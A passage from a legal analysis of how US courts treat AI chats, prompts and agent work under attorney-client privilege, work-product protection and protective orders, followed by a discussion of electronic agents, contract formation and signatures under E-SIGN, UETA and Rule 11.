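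The ruling is less solid than its quotable lines make it seem. Patti denied Gilbarco's request as untimely because it was filed more than two weeks after discovery closed, and he gave his other reasons as alternatives. He also found the material irrelevant, or at best not worth the burden of producing. He did not decide whether a conversation with ChatGPT can meet the conditions for attorney–client privilege.

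Dominguez Braswell examined the subject more thoroughly seven weeks later in Colorado. Archie Morgan, who also had no lawyer, was suing V2X for employment discrimination. V2X had given him confidential documents under a court order, so it wanted to know which AI tool he was using and to restrict what he could upload.

She held that Rule 26(b)(3) protects a self-represented person's AI-assisted preparation. Courts had already protected self-represented people's diaries and personal notes, and the rule doesn't require a person to hire a lawyer to get protection. She also thought self-represented people should get the same protection as everyone else because courts hold them to the same standards.

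Morgan still had to name any tool he had used on the company's confidential documents. He had argued that his choice of software revealed his strategy, but he couldn't explain how, and the company needed the name to find out where its information had gone. Dominguez Braswell also barred both sides from uploading confidential material unless the AI provider's contract forbids training on it, restricts passing it on, and lets the user have it deleted. She acknowledged that this rules out most free or cheap AI tools and puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

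### What separates the results

Later in 2026, other courts had to choose between these approaches. The table shows who used the AI in each case and how the court ruled on the work-product claim.

| Case | Court | Who used the AI | Work product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Federal, New York (criminal) | Defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | Refused |
| *Warner* | Federal, Michigan | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Upheld |
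| *Morgan* | Federal, Colorado | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Upheld, but he had to name the tool |
| *Tate Group* | Texas Business Court | Senior figure in a company with lawyers | Upheld for the chats |
| *Assini* | New York state court | Defendant without a lawyer | Upheld |
| *Shealy* | Massachusetts state court | Plaintiff's girlfriend, without his lawyer | Refused |
| *Fontainebleau* | Federal, Florida | Defendant | Possible, document by document |

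Whether a case is criminal or civil partly explains how judges have ruled. Rule 26(b)(3) doesn't apply in criminal cases, so Rakoff wasn't bound by the word "party". Dominguez Braswell gave this as one reason for not following him. But Rakoff also rejected the reasoning of *Shih*, a civil case, and a Massachusetts judge has since relied on his approach in a business dispute.

In that dispute, *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, Earl Shealy received a letter claiming that a loan was in default. According to New England Biz Law Update (2026), he emailed the letter and the loan documents to his girlfriend, who ran them through ChatGPT and sent him a draft reply. Shealy had a lawyer for the transaction but didn't consult them. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney*, Judge Debra Squires-Lee held that neither the girlfriend nor ChatGPT was his "representative".

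That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Massachusetts rule, which, like the similar federal rule, covers material prepared *for* a party. The girlfriend made the draft for Shealy, whether or not she represented him. A better ground might have been that the draft was a business letter, not preparation for a lawsuit.

Whether the person has a lawyer matters more. All three people without one kept work-product protection, while those with lawyers got mixed results. Dominguez Braswell also distinguished *Heppner* because Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas someone who represents herself is both party and advocate. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) write in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* that all four civil rulings they discuss distinguish *Heppner* on this basis. But Patti signed his order a week before Rakoff's written opinion in *Heppner*, and the company in *Tate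 Group* had lawyers.

The Texas judge, Grant Dorfman, relied instead on his state's rule, which covers material prepared "by or for a party", according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026). But he ordered the company to list the other side's documents that it had shared with ChatGPT. His reading is better for civil cases. If a client lost protection for her own notes by hiring a lawyer, she would be worse off than someone who couldn't afford a lawyer, and the rule's text doesn't require that.

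No lawyer had directed the use of AI in *Heppner* or *Shealy*, and both judges treated this as decisive. Rakoff suggested that if counsel had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent, under the rule that lets lawyers use outside helpers without losing privilege. It isn't entirely clear how involved Heppner's lawyers were. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* reports the government's argument that he hadn't yet retained a defence lawyer when he used Claude. If so, he was in much the same position as Warner and Morgan. However, his lawyers told the court that he had typed in things they had told him.

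The AI company's terms of service mattered to Rakoff because privilege requires confidentiality. They have mattered much less for work product, since storing notes with OpenAI doesn't disclose them to the opponent. In *Assini v. Hayward*, the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for everything in the defendant's account that he had used in the case, but Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena. Spencer Fane expects later courts to examine more closely the settings that let a company keep, review or train on chats.

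The latest of these rulings, issued in Florida on 21 October 2026, fully supports neither camp. The Fontainebleau hotel is suing the rabbi and media personality Shmuley Boteach for defamation, and he tried to withhold all his AI chats. The magistrate judge held that work product can cover AI chats even if no lawyer directed them, but that Boteach must show that he prepared each document for the litigation, according to the law firm Crowell (2026), which tracks such rulings. The hotel may see some of the chats because they could show whether he meant to harm it, which bears on punitive damages, according to Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats*.

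All seven rulings came from trial courts, and Spencer Fane noted in July that appeals courts had not yet addressed the issue. Saiber's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026) predicted that *Heppner* might face significant challenges on appeal. Heppner was later convicted of fraud, so he can challenge the ruling on appeal, but the court could avoid deciding the issue by finding that the 31 documents did not affect the verdict.

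### Third party or instrument

Judges and lawyers disagree about whether typing something into a chatbot counts as telling someone. Quinn Emanuel, the firm that defended Heppner, now argues in *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026) for treating AI platforms as tools. In contrast, the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's view of privilege and likens the AI to a conversation partner.

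Comparing Claude to a word processor helps Heppner most. In 2006 the federal appeals court in New York indicated that privilege can cover a client's own outline of what she wants to discuss with her lawyer, if she then discusses it with him. She surely wouldn't lose that privilege by typing the outline into an online word processor, even though another company stores the file. If Claude is the same kind of tool, Heppner's reports should have had a chance of being privileged.

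Rakoff correctly answered that using a word processor isn't privileged in itself, but Heppner's lawyers were claiming that the notes were privileged because of their purpose. The outcome therefore depends on whether he broke confidentiality by sharing them with Anthropic, and on that question Rakoff relied on the company's privacy policy.

Dominguez Braswell answered that argument, though in a case about work product. Google stores millions of people's emails, and nobody thinks Gmail users have given up all privacy. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that people don't automatically lose their expectation of privacy in information when a company holds it. She acknowledged that *Carpenter* was about police searches. She also thought chatbots invite more candour than email does, because companies design them to engage people and build trust.

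A chatbot differs from a word processor or an email service in two ways. The company may use the text to improve its product, though a suitable contract can prevent this. The chatbot also responds with legal analysis, as a knowledgeable friend might, and a client who tells a friend what her lawyer said usually loses attorney-client privilege. Search engines respond to what people type too, which is why Bloomberg Law says that Heppner's chats were no more privileged than a Google search.

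Calling AI a tool doesn't settle much by itself. Patti reasoned that because AI is a tool, Warner hadn't told anyone anything and so had waived nothing. Squires-Lee started from the same premise in *Shealy* and concluded that ChatGPT's output couldn't contain the mental impressions of an attorney or other representative. Both conclusions can be true, but the second doesn't account for the prompts, which may reveal a good deal about what the person typing them thinks of her case.

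Comparing AI to an instrument works well for waiver of work product, where the only issue is whether the opponent is likely to see the material. The comparison might also protect notes that a client always meant for her lawyer, if a court is willing to extend the reasoning about email. It doesn't help someone who simply asks a chatbot for advice, because no lawyer is involved.

### Confiding in a chatbot instead of a therapist

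Many people tell chatbots about their health and state of mind as well as their legal troubles, and those conversations may also end up in court, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). The same conversations with a human therapist would have the protection that the Supreme Court recognised in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996).

After Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, shot and killed a man, his family sued her. She had about 50 counselling sessions with a licensed clinical social worker after the shooting, and both refused to hand over the notes. The trial judge told the jury it could presume the notes were unfavourable to Redmond, and the jury awarded the family $545,000. The Supreme Court sided with Redmond. It protected confidential communications between a licensed psychotherapist and a patient in the course of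 diagnosis or treatment, and extended this protection to licensed social workers. It also refused to let judges weigh the need for the evidence in each case, because patients have to know in advance whether their conversations will be protected.

A chatbot conversation fails this test because no licensed therapist takes part. Confidentiality would also be doubtful, for the reasons in *Heppner*. If the crash victim seeks damages for anxiety, she may have to disclose even a therapist's notes, since plaintiffs often lose the privilege when they put their mental state at issue. Her chats about the crash would be even easier to obtain, and probably franker. Work-product protection wouldn't cover them, because she was looking for comfort, not preparing a lawsuit.

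The Court reasoned in *Jaffee* that the privilege would keep little evidence out of court, because without it patients would say less to their therapists and little evidence would exist. That argument is weaker for chatbots, since people already confide in them without a privilege. But many of these people probably don't realise that their chats could be used in court, and they may say less as more chats become evidence.

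Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented, asked why the law should protect conversations with a therapist but not with one's mother, who he believed gives most people more help. The majority relied on therapists' professional training and licensing. Any argument for protecting chatbot conversations needs a different basis, because chatbots lack those credentials.

### Proposals for an AI privilege

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something like an "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. OpenAI was then fighting a court order to preserve users' chats as evidence in a copyright case. That November, the historian Nils Gilman proposed a narrower privilege in the New York Times, covering conversations in which people seek counsel or emotional help, with exceptions modelled on a therapist's duty to warn of danger.

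The case for protecting these conversations is that people have the same need to speak candidly whether a professional or a chatbot answers, and that those who can't afford a professional are left without protection. Unlike Redmond, who had a counsellor, the crash victim might have only a chatbot.

Rakoff drew his reply from the law professor Ira Robbins, whose essay *Against an AI Privilege* (2025) argues that the recognised privileges all require a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline. The point about licences is weaker than the point about human relationships, because the law also protects conversations between spouses, who need no licence and face no professional discipline. The point about human relationships is stronger because a privilege keeps evidence out of court to protect something else, and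 the professional privileges come with duties that limit the resulting harm. A lawyer can't help a client to lie in court, and a therapist may have to warn someone in danger.

The more practical problem is how broad the privilege would be. Rakoff cited an estimate that more than 800 million people use one AI platform every week. A privilege for everything they type would keep a large body of evidence out of court, including Boteach's chats about the hotel. If the privilege covered only people seeking advice, courts would have to decide which chats qualify, perhaps message by message. The Supreme Court gave patients a bright-line rule in *Jaffee* to avoid that kind of uncertainty.

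An AI privilege would also need to belong to the user, as attorney–client privilege belongs to the client, who may waive it. Lawyers therefore can't use the privilege to hide their own conduct. If OpenAI could invoke an AI privilege for itself, it could withhold evidence of what its product did. Nippon Life's lawsuit and the one over the young woman's epilepsy medication both depend on chat records.

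Legislatures rather than courts would probably have to create an AI privilege. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court refused to extend legal advice privilege to accountants who give tax advice, and left the question to Parliament. Judges who won't extend the privilege to qualified accountants are unlikely to extend it to a chatbot. In the US, Congress gave accountants a partial version in 1998, which covers tax advice in non-criminal matters. A similarly limited AI privilege looks more realistic than Altman's. It would apply only in civil cases, and only if the provider keeps chats confidential and doesn't train on them. It wouldn't have helped Heppner, because his case was criminal.

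### The same notes in three forms

Suppose the crash victim is suing a driver from another state in federal court. She has half a page of notes on the time of the crash, the weather, her speed, and her glance at the phone, along with a question about whether the glance ruins her claim. State law usually governs whether the notes are privileged, and Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) governs whether they are protected as work product.

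If she writes the notes by hand to take to her lawyer and discusses them at the meeting, privilege probably covers them. If she never speaks to a lawyer, there is no communication for privilege to protect. Work-product protection then depends on why she wrote them. Notes for a lawsuit she expects to bring count as the work of a "party" under the federal rule, but a diary entry from the night of the crash may not. A judge who followed Rakoff's view would ask whether a lawyer had requested the notes.

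If she dictates them to her lawyer, privilege covers what she said, and the lawyer's notes of the meeting count as work product, with extra protection for the lawyer's opinions. This is her safest option, and she can lose the protection mainly through her own actions, such as forwarding the lawyer's summary to her sister.

If she types the notes into a chatbot, privilege almost certainly fails, even if she gives her lawyer a printout the next day. Her best argument would be that she was only drafting for the meeting, but Rakoff rejected a nearly identical argument. If she also pastes in what her lawyer has told her, she may lose the privilege for that advice too. Work product protection is a better hope. Under *Morgan*, she can claim it without a lawyer if she was preparing her case. Once she has a lawyer, she would have to persuade the judge to follow the Texas ruling rather than the Massachusetts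 one.

The two protections cover what she wrote and said to get help, but not the facts. Even if her notes are protected, the other driver's lawyer can still ask her under oath whether she was looking at her phone, and she would have to answer truthfully.

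## Keeping AI work protected when lawyers, experts and agents use it

Once the crash victim hires a lawyer, the law firm does most of the AI work on her case. The lawyer might ask a model to argue against her claim as the other side would. An accident expert might use one to sort phone records, and an AI agent might read the whole file and draft a trial plan. The work-product rule suits this use far better than it suits a client using a chatbot on her own, because the Supreme Court developed the rule to protect lawyers. A careless team can still lose the protection, or violate a court order that protects the other side's documents.

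### Why a lawyer's thinking gets the most protection

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947) arose from the sinking of the tugboat J.M. Taylor in February 1943, which killed five of its crew. According to Quimbee's *Hickman v. Taylor*, a summary for law students, the owners and insurers hired lawyers, one of whom, Fortenbaugh, privately interviewed four survivors after they had testified at a public hearing. In the later lawsuit, the plaintiff demanded the survivors' written statements and an account of what they had told Fortenbaugh. He refused, and the trial court held him and his clients in contempt.

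The Supreme Court sided with Fortenbaugh. It reasoned that the plaintiff could question the survivors himself, and that lawyers would stop writing things down if they had to hand over their notes on demand. The Court accepted that an opponent might sometimes get a witness's written statement, such as when the witness could no longer be found. But no showing of need could justify forcing Fortenbaugh to produce his own memoranda of what survivors had told him. Such notes record what the lawyer thought important, so they reveal strategy. Producing them would also turn the lawyer into a witness to someone else's words.

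The federal rule still has these two levels, which lawyers call fact work product (the lower) and opinion work product (the upper). In *Upjohn Company v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court confirmed that the ordinary showing of need isn't enough to obtain material that reveals a lawyer's mental processes.

### Can an AI be a lawyer's helper?

Work-product protection covers only preparation for litigation. For other legal advice, a lawyer depends on privilege, which usually ends when an outsider learns what was said. The main exception for outside helpers comes from *Kovel*. According to the law firm Morvillo Abramowitz (2012), Kovel was an accountant at a tax law firm, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt after he refused to answer a grand jury's question about a client.

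In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the conviction. It compared an accountant who helps a lawyer follow a client's complicated tax story to an interpreter who helps with a foreign language. Privilege survives if the helper is "necessary, or at least highly useful" to the consultation between client and lawyer, but not if the client is seeking the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

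Courts have kept the Kovel exception narrow, as McGuireWoods' *The Critical Kovel Doctrine Started With a Goofy Analogy* (2025) explains. The Second Circuit later refused to apply it to a tax lawyer's consultation with an investment banker (opinion on FindLaw), because the banker wasn't there to clarify what the client and the lawyer told each other. The First Circuit refused to protect documents that clients had shared with Ernst & Young, because nobody had hired the accountants to help the clients and their lawyers consult.

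Rakoff suggested in *Heppner* that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if counsel had told the defendant to use it. That seems right for some tasks. Suppose the crash victim's lawyer asks her to use the firm's AI tool to turn a year of medical bills and messages into a timeline for their next meeting. The tool does roughly what Kovel did. But if the lawyer tells her to ask the tool whether her claim is strong, she is getting the tool's advice, and *Kovel* probably doesn't apply.

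A lawyer who asks a model for facts or law that the client never had is in much the same position as the tax lawyer who consulted the banker. In that case, the better argument for privilege is that the lawyer is using software, like a research database, and hasn't told anyone anything. Both this argument and the one based on Kovel need a contract that binds the provider to confidentiality, since the privilege in Kovel also depended on the accountant keeping the information confidential.

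The First Circuit's ruling also suggests that the lawyer should give the client a short written instruction, dated before she starts, that names the tool and explains how its output will help the lawyer advise her. It is less clear who else may take part. In *Protecting Privilege and Work Product in Discovery After Heppner and Warner*, Favro thinks it will remain an open question whether an outside vendor's staff may propose prompts under *Kovel* until a court addresses it.

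### Lawyers' prompts after *Tremblay*

*Tremblay v. OpenAI* was an early test of whether an opponent may see a lawyer's prompts. Authors sued OpenAI, alleging that it trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Before suing, their lawyers tested ChatGPT and used some of the results in the complaint. OpenAI wanted all the tests, including those that didn't support the claim.

In June 2024 a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff authors to hand over the prompts and outputs from their lawyers' ChatGPT tests, reasoning that account settings and failed tests were closer to bare facts than to opinions. District judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order that August, according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024). She found that the prompts were opinion work product because the lawyers had written them and they revealed the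 lawyers' views on how to question ChatGPT. Using some results in the complaint didn't waive protection for the rest. An opponent can obtain undisclosed opinion work product through waiver only if the lawyer's impressions are at issue and the need is compelling.

Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics cited this ruling when Anthropic demanded all their tests of Claude. In May 2025, magistrate judge Susan van Keulen agreed in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* that undisclosed prompts and the settings used with them were work product. The publishers had already produced the nearly 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers they relied on, and she refused to order the rest. But she left Anthropic free to ask again about specific claims.

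By December the publishers planned to have an investigator and some of their own people testify that Claude still produced lyrics in response to prompts that "anyone could do", even after Anthropic added safeguards. Van Keulen now ordered them to produce every prompt and answer those witnesses had used after the lawsuit began, including failed attempts, according to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026). She ruled this way because Anthropic had to be able to cross-examine the witnesses. The number of attempts would help show whether getting the lyrics was as easy as they claimed.

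Lawyers did not have to hand over prompts they had run themselves, but the order covered prompts they had drafted and then passed to a witness, as a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) shows. For the period before the lawsuit, the publishers had to give only counts of successful and unsuccessful attempts. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, therefore warns lawyers not to rely much on the work-product label. The protection might last only until someone wants to testify about the results.

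Lawyers run less risk when they use AI to find documents they must hand over. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in June 2026, a California federal court treated generative AI as a new form of the software-assisted review lawyers already used, according to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026). Courts remain reluctant to let an opponent investigate how the review worked unless there is evidence that something specific is missing.

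### An expert who used AI as a sieve

Lawyers have less control over protection when an expert will testify. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing companies linked to Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert is the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which she described as "a sieve", to find the relevant documents in a large collection of the companies' files, and she read what it selected.

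Shell asked for the prompts, and in May 2026 magistrate judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose them. He held that an opponent may examine an expert's method, and that cutting down the documents was part of this expert's method, according to *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (Volokh, 2026). On 20 November district judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order and added a second ground. An expert's report must state the basis for its opinions, and prompts that determine which documents the expert sees are part of that basis, according to *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (Twigger, 2026).

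The LinkedIn lawyers and Kaurov used AI for much the same job, but Kaurov was assisting Oreskes, who will tell a court what the documents show. If Kaurov had searched only for "sea-level rise", Oreskes might never have seen an engineer's memo about storm surges, and Shell couldn't check that without seeing the wording of the search. Federal rules protect drafts of an expert's report and most of the expert's communications with the lawyers, but a prompt to a model is hard to describe as either. The foundation also relied on an agreement about expert materials that it had made with Shell by email in August 2024, but the agreement didn't mention AI.

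The foundation has until 18 December to comply, which may be difficult. It told Shell in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and later argued that the order required it to disclose material that doesn't exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. A log of every run, including the trial runs, would have solved this. It needed to record each prompt, the model version and settings, the date, and the list of documents returned, so that Shell's expert could repeat the search.

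A complete log can also damage a case. In a Texas lawsuit over a 2020 explosion that killed three people, an expert hired by 3M disclosed his ChatGPT prompts. In one, he asked it to show how 3M was "0% at fault" (Koebler, 2026, *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*). The plaintiffs' lawyers said he had used ChatGPT for more than 80% of his report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Experts should write their prompts on the assumption that the other side's lawyer will read them aloud to a jury.

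### Tools that may not see the other side's documents

Litigants also handle their opponents' confidential documents, and courts usually issue a protective order that limits what each side may do with them. These orders increasingly include provisions on AI. *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* (Bush, 2026) counts at least five federal district courts that issued or analysed such provisions between 2025 and early 2026.

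*Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc* restricted AI use more than most cases have. People living within three miles of a chemical facility in Kansas City, Kansas, say its emissions made them ill. An existing order already kept confidential documents out of what the court called open tools, meaning AI tools that learn from what users submit. The defendants asked the court to extend this limit to everything they produced, and magistrate judge Angel Mitchell agreed in March 2026. A court may restrict the use of discovery material for "good cause", a flexible test. Mitchell found good cause because using open tools could expose critical infrastructure and break privacy laws, and because it is practically impossible to delete a document from a model that has trained on it. Both sides may still use closed tools, which keep the material separate.

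The residents objected that they could lawfully post the same non-confidential documents on a public website. That is a good objection, since nobody can reliably take back a web page either. Mitchell answered that AI tools make information available on a much larger scale. She also argued, more persuasively, that if the residents could feed millions of pages to an open tool, companies would produce less and black out more, leaving the residents worse off.

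The residents also complained about cost but gave no figures. Mitchell could have weighed a price comparison between open and closed tools, or the terms of a particular tool that lets users opt out of training. Those terms would have helped because the defendants' strongest point was about deletion, and the residents never answered it directly. After such an order, the useful records are the provider's contract and the notice that the order requires before a party uses a tool.

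### An agent with access to a folder

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas publishes a form protective order with an optional paragraph on AI. Under the court's *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders*, a party that "submits" confidential information to an AI tool must make sure that it can delete the material, that no unauthorised person can access it, and that the environment is secure. Airbnb used the form in its trademark suit against Alan Tillman, who has no lawyer. The two sides agreed to a stricter version, which required anyone who intended to submit such material to certify each safeguard in writing first.

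Tillman kept Airbnb's files in a folder on his own computer and let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work in it. He hadn't certified anything, and he told Airbnb's lawyers that "nothing has been uploaded". *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 magistrate judge Jennifer Wieland ruled that giving Codex access to the files counted as submitting them. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, ordered him to move it where his tools couldn't access it, and made him pay Airbnb's expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case or to strike his filings.

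The ruling makes sense technically as well as linguistically. An agent like Codex may run on the user's computer, but the model that reads the text normally runs on the provider's servers, so when the agent opens a file, at least part of it goes to those servers. Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report. The case would have been harder if the agent could have opened a confidential file but never did, though Wieland's remarks at an earlier hearing suggest that access alone would have been enough for her.

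The certificate and a log of the files the agent opened would have helped him. He might not have been able to give the certificate honestly, because he told Airbnb that he couldn't vouch for the provider's retention and backup systems. He needed a written commitment from the provider before he gave the agent access to the folder. With a log, he could at least have shown how far the breach went.

The Kansas form lets lawyers keep their own work product after a case ends, unless it copies substantial parts of the confidential documents word for word. An agent's saved notes or search index may do that, so the firm has to be able to find and delete them.

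Deletion can also cause problems. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Justice Department told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and what people told it to do. The memo creates no new legal duty, but it singles out arrangements under which the AI provider stores nothing. A law firm can probably satisfy the demands for both deletion and record-keeping by having the provider store nothing and keeping a log on its own systems that lists the opponent's documents by number instead of copying them.

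### Whose mental impressions an agent records

In all these cases, a person decided what to ask. An AI agent may instead get a one-sentence instruction, such as to find the weaknesses in the crash victim's claim, then choose which documents to read and which theories to test, and write forty pages. None of the rulings above concerned a dispute over such a document.

In a federal civil case, the lower level of protection probably applies, because the rule covers documents prepared "by or for" a party and the agent prepared this one for her. It is less clear whether the upper level applies. That level protects the mental impressions and legal theories of a party's "attorney or other representative", and an AI agent isn't a representative in the legal sense, even though the software industry calls it an agent.

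On one reading, the law protects preparation as such. The harm that worried the Court in *Hickman* doesn't depend on who wrote the document. If the other driver's lawyer could demand the forty pages, firms would stop letting agents write down bad news, and the opponent would get the firm's analysis of the case without doing the work. Senior lawyers have always adopted analyses that juniors wrote. Van Keulen's May 2025 order also fits this reading, since it shielded Claude's answers as well as the lawyers' questions. And if protection depended on how much of each document was human work, judges would have to examine the preparation that the rule is meant to keep private.

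On the other reading, the law protects human thought. Rakoff refused protection in *Heppner* partly because the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner made them. *Tremblay* supports this reading because the prompts were protected as the work of the lawyers who crafted them. The court in *Warner* reached the opposite result from *Heppner*, but it was protecting a woman's own thinking that software had reworded. By that logic, the one-sentence instruction, not the forty pages, deserves the strongest protection. Protecting junior lawyers' work also fits this reading, since they are representatives with mental impressions of their own.

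The second reading fits the text of the upper level of protection better, at least until a lawyer works with the document. Once the lawyer has marked it up, rejected two theories and built on a third, the marked-up version shows what the lawyer thinks. Lawyers should usually do this kind of review anyway, since they must check what they file. A judge who follows Rakoff might still ask what the first draft reflected when the agent wrote it.

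This matters less than it might seem, because the other driver's lawyer can get lower-level material only by showing that he can't reasonably obtain the equivalent, and he can run his own agent over the same police report. The danger is with material that nobody can collect again. If an AI agent interviews a witness who later dies, the opponent has a strong claim to the transcript. Fortenbaugh's memoranda were safe because he had chosen what to write down, which isn't true of a word-for-word transcript. For an important witness, the lawyer should do the interview and write the notes.

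### What to settle before an AI touches a case file

- **Who is directing the work.** The lawyer should give clients, investigators and vendors written instructions before they start, with the reason for using the AI, and have them use the firm's account.
- **What the provider may do with the text.** The contract should forbid training, restrict disclosure and promise deletion, including from backups. A privacy policy for consumers seldom does all of this.
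- **What the protective order means by "submit".** If it doesn't mention agents, the parties should agree whether access to a folder counts. Until they do, the safe assumption is that it does.
- **Which folders the agent can open.** The opponent's confidential documents belong somewhere it can't reach until the lawyer has given any notice or certificate that the order requires.
- **Who will testify.** Witnesses and experts should do their AI work separately from the lawyers, and lawyers shouldn't hand them prompts that they want to keep private.
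- **What the two sides have agreed about experts.** An agreement should cover prompts, settings, outputs and failed runs by name.
- **What to keep and where.** Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, advises lawyers to mention chat histories in the letters that tell clients to preserve evidence. Note-taking tools that run in the background belong in those letters too.
- **What a lawyer will add to the agent's analysis.** Dated comments and corrections are the best evidence that the result contains a lawyer's thinking.
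- **What to destroy when the case ends.** The list should include the agent's memory and indexes, and someone should test whether deleting them actually works.

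## Getting a valid signature on AI work

Someone usually has to sign an AI-produced document before it has legal effect. A signature can identify the signer, show that the signer agrees to the document, certify that the signer checked it, and establish who is responsible if it is wrong. A parcel receipt needs only identification, a settlement agreement needs identification and agreement, and a complaint filed in court needs all four.

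Software can already identify a person and agree on their behalf. Certification is harder to delegate to software, because the people who rely on it want to know that someone who could have refused looked at the document and chose to sign it.

### Contracts that AI agents sign

Suppose the crash victim tells an AI agent to rent her a car for three days, and it books one through the rental company's automated system. The contract can bind her even though no human on either side reads it.

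The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as any automated tool, such as a computer program, that can start a transaction or respond to one without a person reviewing the action at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

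The parallel state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for the states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the version on the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction* page. According to the drafters' commentary, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

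Section 9 deals with attribution. If a company's computer orders goods when stock runs low and puts the company's name on the order, both the order and the signature are the company's. The commentary calls an electronic agent a tool and makes whoever uses it responsible for the results. The drafters chose the word "tool" so that somebody would always be bound. In the Nippon Life case, OpenAI uses the same word to argue that ChatGPT can't have practised law.

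Section 10(2) lets a person undo a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot waive this right by contract. If the crash victim types 30 days instead of 3 and the rental site books the car without a confirmation screen, she can cancel the booking.

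If her own AI agent makes the same slip, section 10(2) doesn't help her, because it covers only errors made by individuals. The commentary leaves an agent's errors mainly to the general law of mistake. People who use AI agents are therefore less protected than people who click for themselves. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since in their examples only the shops and manufacturers had electronic agents.

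It is also unclear whether a contract binds her when the agent exceeds its instructions, such as by agreeing to $500 a day when she set a $50 limit. E-SIGN leaves other law to decide whether the agent's act counts as hers. Baker McKenzie points to agency law, which distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gave, from apparent authority, which the principal's words or conduct led the other side to believe in. If she gave the agent her login and payment card and the rental company couldn't see the limit, the company has a good argument that the contract binds her. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions, but they foresaw that AI might one day learn and rewrite its own, and left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

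Section 11 of the uniform act allows a notary to sign electronically, but the commentary says the notary should still be in the room and check the buyer's identity. Many states have since allowed notaries to do this by video, but a human notary still checks the buyer's identity.

US Department of Justice lawyers concluded that the President may direct someone else to affix his signature to a bill, but the President must make the decision to sign it.

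### Robb v. Smith and Rule 11

*Robb v. Smith*, an 1841 Illinois case, shows how a court paper differs from a contract. The petition that started the lawsuit was signed "John Smith, Sen., by Thomas Morgan, agent", and Morgan wasn't a licensed lawyer. The trial court let the case proceed, but the Illinois Supreme Court reversed. Smith could have signed for himself or had a lawyer sign, but an unlicensed agent could not sign for him.

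The judges found nothing wrong with what the petition said. Morgan could have signed a contract for Smith, but not a petition in a lawsuit. The judges reasoned that clients can't assess the skill of the people they trust with a lawsuit, and that the court's power to disbar bad lawyers would mean little if those lawyers could keep handling lawsuits as "agents".

Today Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer of record to sign every pleading and motion in a federal civil case, or the party herself if she has no lawyer. Anyone who signs, files or later defends such a paper certifies, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that:

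- it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- existing law, or a serious argument for changing the law, supports its legal claims;
- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after investigation.

The committee that drafts the rule wanted to make litigants "stop-and-think". How much inquiry is reasonable depends partly on how much time the signer had and whether she relied on another lawyer. But in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signer can't leave the judgment to a trusted subordinate or even a partner. In 1991 the Court held that a represented party who signs has the same personal duty, and that courts must judge compliance by what was reasonable, not by the signer's good faith.

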